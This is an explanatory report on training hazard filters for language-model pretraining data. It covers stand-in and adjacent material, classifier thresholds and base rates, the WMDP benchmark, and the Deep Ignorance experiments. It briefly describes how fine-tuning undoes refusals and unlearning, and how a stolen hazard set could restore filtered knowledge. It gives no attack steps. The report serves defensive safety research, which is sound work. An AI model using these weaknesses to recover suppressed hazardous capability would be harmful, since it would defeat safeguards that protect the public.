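# Training Hazard Filters on Harmless and Synthetic Stand-in Data

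## Why hazard filters are trained on stand-in material

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training. A program runs a very large collection of text, called a corpus, through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of the Beam model's corpus as 23.8 trillion tokens.

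A pretraining corpus contains more text than anyone can read, and some of it teaches things that a developer would prefer the model not to know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of virology papers, which might make a model better at helping with harmful work in biology. A hazard filter is a program that scores the documents and removes those it rates as dangerous before pretraining begins.

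Developers could instead train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or apply "unlearning" methods that suppress what it has learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful examples have repeatedly been enough to undo both. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Filtering seems to last longer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested models pretrained on filtered text by training them for up to 10,000 steps on biothreat-related documents. They resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. However, they could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and filtering appears to be much less effective against dispositions such as toxicity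 than against technical knowledge.

### How a filter tells documents apart

A modern corpus holds at least hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little compute per document. A list of forbidden words uses the least, but it is crude. A list containing "pathogen" flags a newspaper report on an outbreak and a school worksheet as well as a laboratory protocol. A classifier, a small model that gives each document a score, can make finer distinctions. O'Brien and colleagues used a word list to select which documents their classifier would score.

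A classifier learns from documents that people or another model have labelled "remove" or "keep". A training program adjusts the classifier until the "remove" documents score high and the "keep" documents score low. It needs both kinds, because a classifier trained only on "remove" examples could give every document the top score without making a mistake in training. The "keep" examples also have to resemble the "remove" examples. If they are all recipes and football reports, the classifier may learn to recognise scientific prose instead of hazardous content, and the filter will remove a lot of ordinary chemistry and medicine.

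In a made-up example, a developer wants to remove documents about a harmless subject, beekeeping, from a corpus. The developer tests a filter on 10,000 documents, 100 of which are actually about beekeeping. The filter gives each document a score between 0 and 1 and removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

| Threshold | Documents removed | Of these, about beekeeping | Precision | Recall | F1 |
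|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 490 | 98 | 20% | 98% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 90 | 60% | 90% | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 75 | 60 | 80% | 60% | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of removed documents that are about beekeeping. Recall is the share of beekeeping documents that the filter removed. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either of them is low. The middle threshold has the highest F1. But F1 treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, and a developer who cared more about removing every beekeeping document might choose a threshold of 0.2, even though the filter would also remove 392 harmless documents in every 10,000.

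Even a small error rate misclassifies many documents in a real corpus. With 500 million documents in the same proportions, the middle threshold would leave in half a million beekeeping documents and wrongly remove three million others. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may discover bad filtering only at the end of a long training run, when fixing it means training the model again from scratch.

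The table also holds only for documents like the ones in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a filter and the data it processes in use. The difference may be only in how often a subject appears. If beekeeping makes up one document in 10,000 instead of one in 100, and the filter errs at the same rates as before, the middle threshold wrongly removes about 6,060 documents for every 90 it removes correctly, and precision falls from 60% to about 1.5%. The kind of writing may also differ. If the test documents were all manuals, but the corpus contains many forum posts about swarms and court reports about stolen hives, some of them in Portuguese, recall might be 50% rather than 90%, and the table would not show this.

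### The trouble with a labelled set of dangerous text

Collecting real documents about weapons-relevant science is itself dangerous, unlike collecting documents about a harmless subject such as beekeeping. The standard term for this danger comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information could cause harm or help someone cause it.

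Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can work out in detail without help. The attention hazard matters most for filters. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through many possible methods, so pointing to a particularly potent piece of information adds risk even when it is already public.

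A labelled hazard set spares a thief the work of searching for dangerous material. Even if every document in it came from the open web, someone with expertise has already gone through the literature and labelled the dangerous part, along with similar but harmless documents. More accurate labels improve the filter, but they also make the dataset more useful to anyone who steals it.

An attacker who stole a hazard set could, without even reading it, use it to teach a model what the filter had kept from it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good data of this kind may become the main bottleneck for such attacks. They note that WMDP, a public set of questions and texts that only approximates hazardous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues, an overlapping group writing later, are less sure that the need for data holds attackers back much. Either way, the builder has reason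 to guard the set, since a leak would remove whatever protection the scarcity of data provides.

Researchers already act on this worry. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents that their filter had removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose, the researchers cite Bostrom and withhold the filtered data, the model weights and the code for further training. They also consider their main finding, that an attacker can reverse the filtering with fairly few resources, a possible information hazard. Choosing harmless training examples cannot remove every hazard, because any working filter produces a collection of the most dangerous documents in the corpus.

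### Stand-ins and their uses

Handling risk is the chance that collecting, reading, storing or sharing the data used to build a filter will cause harm. To lower this risk, builders use stand-ins, meaning any material that replaces hazardous text.

One kind of stand-in is adjacent material, which is real, published text that covers subjects close to the hazard and that the builder judges safe enough to handle. If beekeeping were the dangerous subject, articles on pollination, wasps and the price of honey would serve. Another kind is the synthetic near-hazard example, which a language model writes to resemble hazardous content. For beekeeping, this would be a made-up hive manual that sounds convincing but may be wrong in every measurement. (Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so a manual that was wrong throughout would fall outside it, but it is difficult to know that the manual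 is wrong.) A third kind is the redacted document, a real hazardous text in which someone has deleted, replaced or summarised the dangerous particulars. It keeps the vocabulary and layout of the original, but somebody has to handle the original to produce it.

A builder can use any of these to train a filter, set its threshold or test it, and the material must meet higher standards for each successive use. Training requires a large and varied set of examples, but individual examples can be rather poor. A classifier can learn from many documents that are roughly right, and a later test can expose what it failed to learn.

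To set the threshold, the builder needs examples that score as real hazardous documents would. Suppose the builder chooses 0.5 because nearly all the made-up hive manuals score above it. If genuine manuals tend to score 0.4, most of them will pass into the corpus. If they tend to score 0.9, the builder could have set a higher threshold and kept a lot more harmless text.

Stand-in material must meet the highest standard when it is used for testing. A bad training example makes the filter somewhat less accurate, which a good test reveals, but a bad test example makes the measured accuracy wrong, and no later step corrects it. Test examples also need to be independent of the training examples, as well as realistic. *DETER* (2026), a study of a method for suppressing chosen knowledge during pretraining, uses a single classifier both to select training documents and to sort part of the test material,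 and acknowledges that the two may share blind spots. The same concern applies to a filter whose training and test examples come from the same language model or the same few journals.

*DETER* also uses a proxy domain, which is easy to confuse with a stand-in. A proxy domain is a harmless subject that researchers treat as if it were the hazard so that they can test a whole method in the open. The *DETER* researchers set out to suppress medical knowledge, although they had no objection to medicine. Real examples from a proxy domain are readily available because the subject is harmless, whereas with a stand-in the target is still dangerous and only the examples are harmless. Beekeeping was a small proxy domain for the filter above, which used real beekeeping documents.

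Proxy domains and stand-ins leave different things unproved. Success in a proxy domain does not show that the method works on another subject, and *DETER* states that its results, from models of up to about a billion parameters, do not establish that it works for genuinely hazardous capabilities. Success with stand-ins does not show that the filter works on other documents about the same subject. Researchers can also combine the two, for example by training a filter on articles about pollination and testing it on real hive manuals. This measures how well a filter trained on stand-ins works on real documents about a harmless subject, which is hard to measure for a dangerous one. The vocabulary in the literature does not reflect the distinction between proxy domains and stand-ins. The "biothreat proxy knowledge" of O'Brien and colleagues is knowledge close to a real hazard, so documents about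 it are adjacent material.

### What developers disclose

Little is known about which of these methods commercial developers use. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) states that most frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced models, include basic data filtering in their safety work. But in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at developers that had publicly mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, and found that none gave precise details of what they had filtered, how they had done it, how much they had removed or how they had judged the result.

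Casper and colleagues checked this more systematically. They read the documentation for ten widely downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025, one per organisation, looking for any mention of choosing training data with safety in mind. They found one for six of the families. The mention was one to three sentences long for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, and a paragraph for three others. Only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a dedicated section. These counts slightly overstate how much developers report about filtering pretraining data, because some of the longer passages concern later stages of training. Casper and colleagues also note that a developer may filter without mentioning it.

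The documents of 2026 are hardly fuller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards in general. On data filtering, the leading companies' statements are uniformly thin:

- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence in its section on data and training, which mentions a processing pipeline and the reduction of personal information.
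- OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists techniques that the company may use: keyword rules, classifiers, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. It gives no quantities or error rates, and the techniques are aimed at illegal content. A virology paper in a journal is normally legal.
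- Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification".
- Reflection AI's report on Beam runs to more than 150 pages and gives safety filtering a single paragraph. The company removed duplicates, sexual and similar content, and unnecessary personal data. Detection tailored to individual harms is something it promises for the future.

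Anthropic has disclosed more elsewhere. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes rewriting a set of rules with expert advice, developing new training data from those rules and retraining a classifier on that data. But that classifier screens conversations with the finished model, not the pretraining corpus. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the remainder. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and useful capabilities survived. The post reports an experiment and does not describe how Anthropic prepares the data for its products.

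Developers have defensible reasons for withholding some details of their filters. A published word list or threshold would help people write text that slips past the filter, and a detailed list of removed topics would create an attention hazard. The danger is less clear in stating what fraction of a corpus a filter removed, or its recall on a test set, and omitting such figures makes filters harder to compare. Casper and colleagues note that filtering sharply reduced knowledge of biological risks in two research projects, while another study found one implementation ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. They cannot compare such cases precisely because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power this took.

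Published research therefore has to supply most of the evidence on whether a filter trained on stand-ins also catches real hazardous material, a property known as transfer, and whether avoiding that material when building the filter makes anyone safer.

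## Choosing harmless material close to the hazard

Adjacent material has to be close enough to the hazard to be useful for training a filter, yet still safe to handle. The best-documented attempt at this balance is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry) and is accompanied by collections of text on biology and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues wanted to measure hazardous knowledge in finished models and to test unlearning methods. Other researchers later used the material to build filters, although some of its design choices are better suited to testing models.

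### Precursors, neighbours and components

Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels. The bottom level is general science that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. The top level is knowledge that would directly help someone build a weapon. WMDP's questions come from the middle level, which includes expert-level virology. Publishing questions from the top level would have helped attackers, so they collected knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of top-level knowledge. They expected that a model without this middle-level knowledge would also lack much of the top level.

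Suppose the dangerous part of beekeeping is breeding queens. A precursor is something breeders build on, such as research into how a colony raises a new queen after the old one dies. A neighbour appears in the same manuals but is a little less dangerous, such as how to tell that a hive has lost its queen. A component is one of the several skills a breeder needs, such as moving a day-old larva into an artificial cell without injuring it.

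Li and colleagues illustrate each relation with a different field. In biology, they treat research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens as a precursor to developing new viruses. In chemistry, where questions within a topic vary widely in danger, they collect neighbours from near the boundary. In cybersecurity, they ask about components because a cyberweapon needs several, and they choose those with mainly offensive uses. By the same rule, a queen-breeding set would include the handling of larvae but leave out carpentry, which breeders need for hive boxes but many other people also use.

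This reasoning concerns what a model can do once it has lost some knowledge, whereas a filter's performance depends on whether dangerous documents look like the stand-ins. A model without the research on how colonies replace their queens might be unable to work out breeding, but a filter trained on that research could still let through a breeder's terse checklist that uses none of the same vocabulary. A filter trained on components would be more likely to catch the checklist, which has to mention larvae somewhere, but it would also miss more documents that only explain how to put the steps together.

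### From threat models to reviewed questions

Li and colleagues chose what to ask about by first drawing up threat models, which describe the steps someone might take to carry out an attack. The biological model starts with the idea, continues through repeated rounds of designing, building, testing and learning, and ends with release. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might face during these steps. The biology questions have six topic labels: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics and easy editing, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vector research, and expanding access.

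Starting from steps rather than a list of alarming subjects makes it easier to notice a step with no questions. Some of WMDP's gaps are deliberate. Li and colleagues explain that they could not publicly list every area of dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful applications), and they cover release mostly through historical cases. A filter trained on the same material probably inherits these gaps, because the material contains few examples of the subjects that experts thought too sensitive to mention.

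At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. In a separate safety review, specialists flagged any question they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues immediately dropped it. Most of the concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined every question in those fields. Outside lawyers also helped check the set against two sets of US export-control rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations. These restrict the sharing of some technical information as well as the sale of goods.

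Li and colleagues say WMDP's questions cost over $200,000, about $55 each, while O'Brien and colleagues cite that figure for the datasets and evaluations together. Much of the money presumably paid for expert time, and a builder who needs adjacent material for a different hazard would have to pay for expert time again.

### The biology corpora

Besides the biology questions, Li and colleagues assembled two corpora of papers from PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature. The forget corpus, which represents what a model should lose, has 24,453 papers, including those that the question writers used. The retain corpus, which represents what a model should keep, has 66,360. Li and colleagues built it by sampling papers from across general biology, leaving out everything in the forget corpus, and using keywords to exclude papers on the benchmark's topics.

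They don't describe grading individual biology papers for danger, so a paper's subject seems to have been enough to put it in the forget corpus. They were stricter with cybersecurity. After a keyword search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, they had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive cybersecurity content, and kept only passages that scored at least 9. They told the model not to count passages that discussed the subject without enough detail to act on. A filter trained on the biology corpora therefore learns something closer to recognizing the topic, while one trained on the cybersecurity corpus learns something closer to recognizing text that would help an attacker.

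The keyword exclusion leaves a gap in the biology material. A harmless paper that happens to use an excluded word (a history of vaccination, perhaps) may be in neither corpus. Such words would then appear almost entirely in "remove" examples, and a filter trained on the two corpora might learn to flag documents for the words themselves. Outsiders cannot easily measure the gap because Li and colleagues did not share the keywords or say which questions came from which papers, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. O'Brien and colleagues, who trained their own filter on these corpora, also worried that nearly all the documents are scientific papers. The same knowledge can appear in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam.

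### The test on withheld questions

Li and colleagues write that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, which is a stronger claim than that the benchmark's questions lie near the hazard. They offer an experiment as evidence.

The experiment used 122 biology questions that were too hazardous to publish. Li and colleagues used the public material to apply their own unlearning method, RMU, to models. RMU retrains a few of a model's layers so that text from the forget corpus produces large, meaningless internal signals, while ordinary text produces nearly the same signals as before. Li and colleagues then checked whether the models had also lost the knowledge behind the withheld questions.

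On the public biology questions, RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 63.7% to 31.2%. The larger Yi-34B fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. Guessing gives 25%. Li and colleagues report the scores on the withheld questions only in a chart, but the Center for AI Safety, in its summary *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes the result as successful removal of knowledge from both sets. (The Center convened the consortium behind WMDP with the company Scale AI.)

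This result supports using adjacent material, since unlearning aimed at the stand-in also affected the more dangerous knowledge that the builders had withheld. It is weaker evidence that WMDP scores track danger, because RMU also cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the virology section of MMLU, a general exam for language models, from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance. A method that removes introductory virology knowledge will also lower scores on hazardous virology questions, whether or not the public questions are well chosen. A better test would compare models whose WMDP scores differ for ordinary reasons, such as different training data, and check whether the scores predict performance on the withheld set.

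The test also has only 122 questions, so chance alone can move a score of around 30% by about eight points either way. It covers only biology, and it measures answers to exam questions instead of the ability to carry out a task. Li and colleagues note that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps that a weapon requires. The experiment also does not involve a filter, so it does not show whether a classifier trained on the forget corpus would recognise hazardous documents.

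### Guessable answers

A model can also do well on WMDP without knowing much biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, against 25% by chance. Perhaps the question writers worded the correct option more carefully than the wrong ones.

To test how much such clues help, O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly has a knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, almost a third of the set. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20 questions.

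O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected subsets. WMDP-Bio Robust leaves out the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. In WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze, the model sees only the question, without the answer options. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. This subset leaves out 197 questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with the option "all of the above", and keeps the other 1,076.

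| Model | All biology questions | The 405 guessable questions | Robust | Verified Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Gemma 3 4B beats the unfiltered model by eight points on the full set but has no lead in the cloze format, so some of that lead may have come from skill at comparing options. The version of the test also affects how well a filter seems to work. A model pretrained with the stricter of O'Brien and colleagues' two filters scores 24.4% on Verified Cloze, which is no better than guessing, but 34.7% on Robust and 39.9% on the full set, where the filter appears to have partly failed.

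The Robust subset is probably an imperfect correction. It keeps questions that only two of the three models could guess, and it may discard some that do test knowledge. For example, if a question about drones offers four statements about bees and only one is true, a model that knows about bees can choose it without seeing the question. These problems with the questions do not affect the papers in the corpora or a filter trained on them. But a builder who uses the questions to check whether a filter worked should use the corrected subsets.

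### How broadly to filter

The choice of stand-in also determines how much a filter will remove. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus would help someone breed queen bees. Some are breeding manuals, more are general bee research, and a few are papers on how other insects feed their larvae. The invented figures below assume a filter that recognises its subject perfectly.

| What the filter removes | Dangerous documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Harmless documents lost for each extra dangerous one |
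|---|---|---|---|
| Texts on queen breeding | 360 | 40 | 0.1 |
| All texts on bees | 860 | 9,540 | 19 |
| All texts on insects | 1,000 | 209,400 | about 1,400 |

The narrow filter has a precision of 90%, but it leaves 640 dangerous documents in the corpus. If those documents together cover every step, a model may still learn the whole method, and the filter will have achieved very little. The widest filter removes every dangerous document, but it also removes the entomology literature. Catching the last 140 dangerous documents removes about twenty times as many harmless ones as catching the first 860.

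Li and colleagues also faced this choice with WMDP. They wrote questions mainly about offensive knowledge, because removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols could hurt legitimate users. They left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. Even so, unlearning reduced accuracy on introductory virology to chance, while Zephyr-7B's score on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. They attribute the virology loss partly to their choice of retain text. RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles than with the biology retain corpus, but the articles gave little indication of which biology to spare.

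O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as acceptable is hard, and they took performance on WMDP as their target instead of drawing their own boundary. Their filters plainly made some mistakes, such as removing a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short. A better classifier would keep that article, but someone would still have to decide whether to keep virology.

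Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, argued on X in 2026 that the drawbacks of effective filtering outweigh its benefits. He said Anthropic had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and found that removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on what models could do, while broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have improved those results, but Wei thought success would probably mean removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make models much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models increasingly look up information. Anthropic preferred to screen conversations with classifiers, which it can update when new attacks appear.

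Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that outsiders needed more evidence before deciding for or against filtering. He asked how much knowledge of neighbouring subjects the models lost for a given drop in dangerous capability, whether Anthropic used a simple word list or a filter with several stages, and whether it ran these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, adding extra general biology made up for most of the lost benign knowledge. The filtered models scored close to chance on WMDP without a notable loss on MMLU's biology questions.

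That last result is weaker evidence against Wei's objection than it seems, because the biology questions were only at high-school and college level. O'Brien and colleagues excluded MMLU's virology section because it overlaps with WMDP. This is reasonable, since a working filter should lower scores there, but virology is also where filtering is most likely to remove useful science. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and performed well below the best models of that size, so they had little advanced biology knowledge to lose.

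Wei's account is also hard to weigh, in this case because it gives no figures. It is in tension with the experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who had reported in 2025 that useful capabilities survived filtering. Filtering may still work for larger models, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that removing individual tokens, instead of whole documents, becomes more effective with scale. Wei's point about looking things up is stronger, because the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could use dangerous information once it was in the prompt.

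To avoid part of the trade-off, O'Brien suggested that a developer could pretrain one model on filtered data for nearly everyone, then continue training a copy on the removed material and offer that copy only to registered users such as biologists. This would also address Anthropic's complaint that filtering is "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities. Anthropic has instead explored confining dual-use knowledge to a removable part of a model's weights.

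Both approaches depend on controlling who gets the full version. A developer that keeps its weights private can do that and can also screen conversations, so it has less need for a broad filter. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can do neither, so it has more reason to use a broad filter and accept the loss of some useful science.

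## Training a filter on adjacent science and setting its threshold

O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest public account of a hazard filter trained on adjacent material. They used the WMDP biology corpora unchanged, with forget papers as examples of what to remove and retain papers as examples of what to keep. They then had to use these papers to train a filter that could sort more than 400 million documents, most of them unlike scientific papers, and decide how suspicious a document had to look before the filter removed it.

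The filter has two stages. A blocklist of technical terms picks out documents that might concern the target subject, and a classifier then scores only those documents.

### Building the blocklist

To build the blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 forget papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and asked it for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, excluding words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common. The model then judged whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. From the remaining terms, the researchers kept only the 6,178 that had at least 40% of their occurrences in forget papers. They chose 40% by testing several values on a validation set, a batch of labelled documents held back for such choices.

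Under the 40% rule, a term can make the blocklist even if most of its occurrences are in harmless biology. A published random sample of 100 terms includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "memory b cells". One such term is weak evidence, so a document goes to the classifier only if it contains at least two blocklisted terms. This rule escalated 8.42% of documents in the pretraining corpus and 9.36% in the annealing corpus, a smaller collection used for the last stage of training, with more scientific papers and exam-style questions.

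The blocklist comes first because looking up words takes very little computing power. The most thorough version of the filter, including the preparation of its training data, used 0.83% as much computing power as training the language model. If the classifier had read every document, the figure would have been about 3.5%, assuming that escalated documents are of average length. But a document that the blocklist misses never reaches the classifier, so the whole filter cannot have higher recall than the blocklist.

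### Papers, rewrites and web pages

The classifier is a retrained version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed for tasks such as classifying text. It gives each document a score between 0 and 1. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Because the WMDP corpora consist almost entirely of scientific papers, they took three steps to make the training data more varied.

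| Training documents | "Remove" | "Keep" | Share labelled "remove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents from the WMDP collections | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

A Llama model rewrote every forget paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. (The study gives the model's size as 8 billion parameters in one place and 70 billion in another.) The prompts told the model to act as a professor. For the lecture, it had to keep all the technical terms and numbers and add rhetorical questions and cues for slides. For example, a paper on how honeybees choose a nest site might become a lecture that opens with the question of how ten thousand bees agree on a hole in a tree. For the exam, the model had to write multiple-choice questions on details that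 were probably unique to the paper.

The rewrites change a paper's form but keep its content, so they are as safe to handle as the original. But they cover a narrow range of forms. The articles and lectures are all at graduate level, and nothing in the set resembles an amateur's forum post or a badly scanned manual. The set is also entirely in English, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this caused errors on translation exercises in the annealing corpus.

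The researchers also rewrote a sample of general biology papers. Without these, every lecture in the training data would have been labeled "remove", and the classifier could have learned to flag lectures. The sample was too small to prevent this entirely. 71% of the rewrites are labeled "remove", compared with 21% of the originals (see the table), so a classifier could still gain some accuracy by detecting Llama's writing style. The test set has a similar imbalance, so a classifier that made this mistake would score higher on it too. Rewriting equal shares of the forget and retain papers would have avoided the problem.

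More "keep" examples came from the other collections that accompany WMDP, which cover economics, law, physics, chemistry and offensive cybersecurity. They train the classifier not to flag text just because it is technical. Even cybersecurity documents that another filter ought to remove are labeled "keep", because this filter is only meant to find biology.

The web pages are the only training documents of the kind that the filter would mostly process in use. O'Brien and colleagues took about 75,000 pages that the blocklist had flagged in DCLM, the web collection that made up their pretraining corpus, and had Llama 3.3 70B label them. They instructed it to mark borderline pages "remove" and to lean toward "remove" on technical text about COVID. These pages make difficult "keep" examples because each contains at least two blocklist terms. But the labels come only from a language model, and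 the classifier will tend to reproduce any consistent error in them. Even with the web pages included, nine in ten "remove" examples are forget papers or rewrites of them.

### Keeping the versions of a paper together

O'Brien and colleagues split their documents into training, validation and test sets, keeping all versions of a paper in the same set. If they had shuffled the versions freely, the nest-site lecture might have ended up in the training set and the nest-site exam in the test set. The classifier could then label the exam correctly by recognizing the place names and measurements, and so score well on the test without having learned anything that would help it classify a new paper.

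The blocklist also has to be built without the test papers, so its terms came only from papers in the training set. This separation has limits, because two papers from one laboratory can still fall into different sets, and every forget paper comes from the same database. The test therefore measures how the filter handles new papers similar to those it was trained on.

### How accurate the blocklist is

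The blocklist has a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3% on the WMDP documents and their rewrites. Adding the web pages to the test raises recall to 98.2% and lowers precision to 44.0%. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filter probably catches the vast majority of the documents it is meant to catch.

For web pages, the recall figure does not support this conclusion. The researchers picked the test pages from those that the blocklist had flagged, so the blocklist was bound to flag all of them again. All 1,027 "remove" pages therefore count as successes and all 6,637 "keep" pages count as false alarms. Adding these counts to the results for the WMDP documents gives the published precision and recall to within rounding. Pages that explain the same science in everyday words would not contain two listed terms, so the test could not have included them, and nobody knows how many exist.

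Llama marked only 11% of the web pages "remove". If these pages are typical of what the blocklist flags on the web, its precision there is about 11%, well below the 44% in the test. Filtering with the blocklist alone would then have removed about eight harmless documents from the training data for each relevant one.

O'Brien and colleagues read a few of the documents the filter removed from the real corpora and concluded that its false-alarm rate is probably high. They did not measure its accuracy on those corpora, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. Even with the classifier in use, the filter removed a news report on oil prices that mentioned a COVID variant, a programmer's question about protecting compiled code, and a translation exercise with a sentence on drought monitoring. Most of the removals from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, looked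 like mistakes. The documents removed from a collection of academic papers were mostly about biomedicine, public health and virology, which are much closer to the classifier's training data.

### Rare documents and false alarms

A filter's precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of documents in a collection that are hazardous. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,000,000 documents in a corpus are hazardous, and that a filter flags 98% of them and 8% of the harmless documents. It will flag 980 hazardous documents and 79,920 harmless ones, so only 1.2% of the 80,900 flagged documents are hazardous. On a test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, the same filter would flag 980 hazardous documents and 80 harmless ones, and its precision would be 92%.

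In general, with a base rate *b*, a recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f* (the share of harmless documents flagged):

precision = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, most of the documents the filter flags are harmless. To reach even 50% precision in this corpus without losing recall, the filter would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 8% to about 0.1%.

The same effect can lead a builder to the wrong threshold. Suppose the builder tries three thresholds on a balanced set of stand-ins, half of them labelled hazardous, and picks the one with the highest F1. (The figures are invented.)

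| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 on the balanced set | Precision in the corpus | F1 in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 8% | 0.95 | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 0.94 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| High | 70% | 0.05% | 0.82 | 58% | 0.64 |

The low threshold does better on the balanced set, but the high threshold does better in the corpus. On the balanced set, switching from the low threshold to the high one keeps 80 more harmless documents but lets through 280 more hazardous ones. In the corpus, the same switch lets through the same 280 hazardous documents but keeps about 79,400 more harmless ones. A developer might still choose the low threshold after deciding that 280 hazardous documents matter more than 79,400 harmless ones, but results from the balanced set alone wouldn't show that there was a choice to make.

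There is a standard correction for a changed base rate. It follows from Bayes' rule, which Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write in terms of odds. The odds that a document with a given score is hazardous equal the base-rate odds, *b* ÷ (1 − *b*), multiplied by how much more often hazardous documents get that score than harmless ones do. If only the base rate changes, the second factor stays the same, and so:

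new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

Suppose the filter's scores are calibrated on the balanced set, so that 90% of the documents there that score 0.9 are hazardous, which is odds of 9 to 1. The balanced set has one hazardous document for every harmless one, but the corpus has one for every 999. The odds for a document in the corpus that scores 0.9 are therefore 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. A document there would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being hazardous. Correcting for the base rate does not change how the filter ranks documents, so a builder can make the correction by moving the threshold.

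To use the correction, the builder has to know the base rate in the corpus, which is hard to measure when hazardous documents are rare. The builder can estimate it from the share of documents the filter flags, by subtracting the false-alarm rate and then dividing by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate. In the example, (8.09% − 8%) ÷ (98% − 8%) gives the correct base rate, 0.1%. But if the builder believed the false-alarm rate was 7.9% instead of 8%, the estimate would double.

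The corrected threshold will still be wrong if real hazardous documents tend to score lower than the stand-ins, however well the builder knows the base rate.

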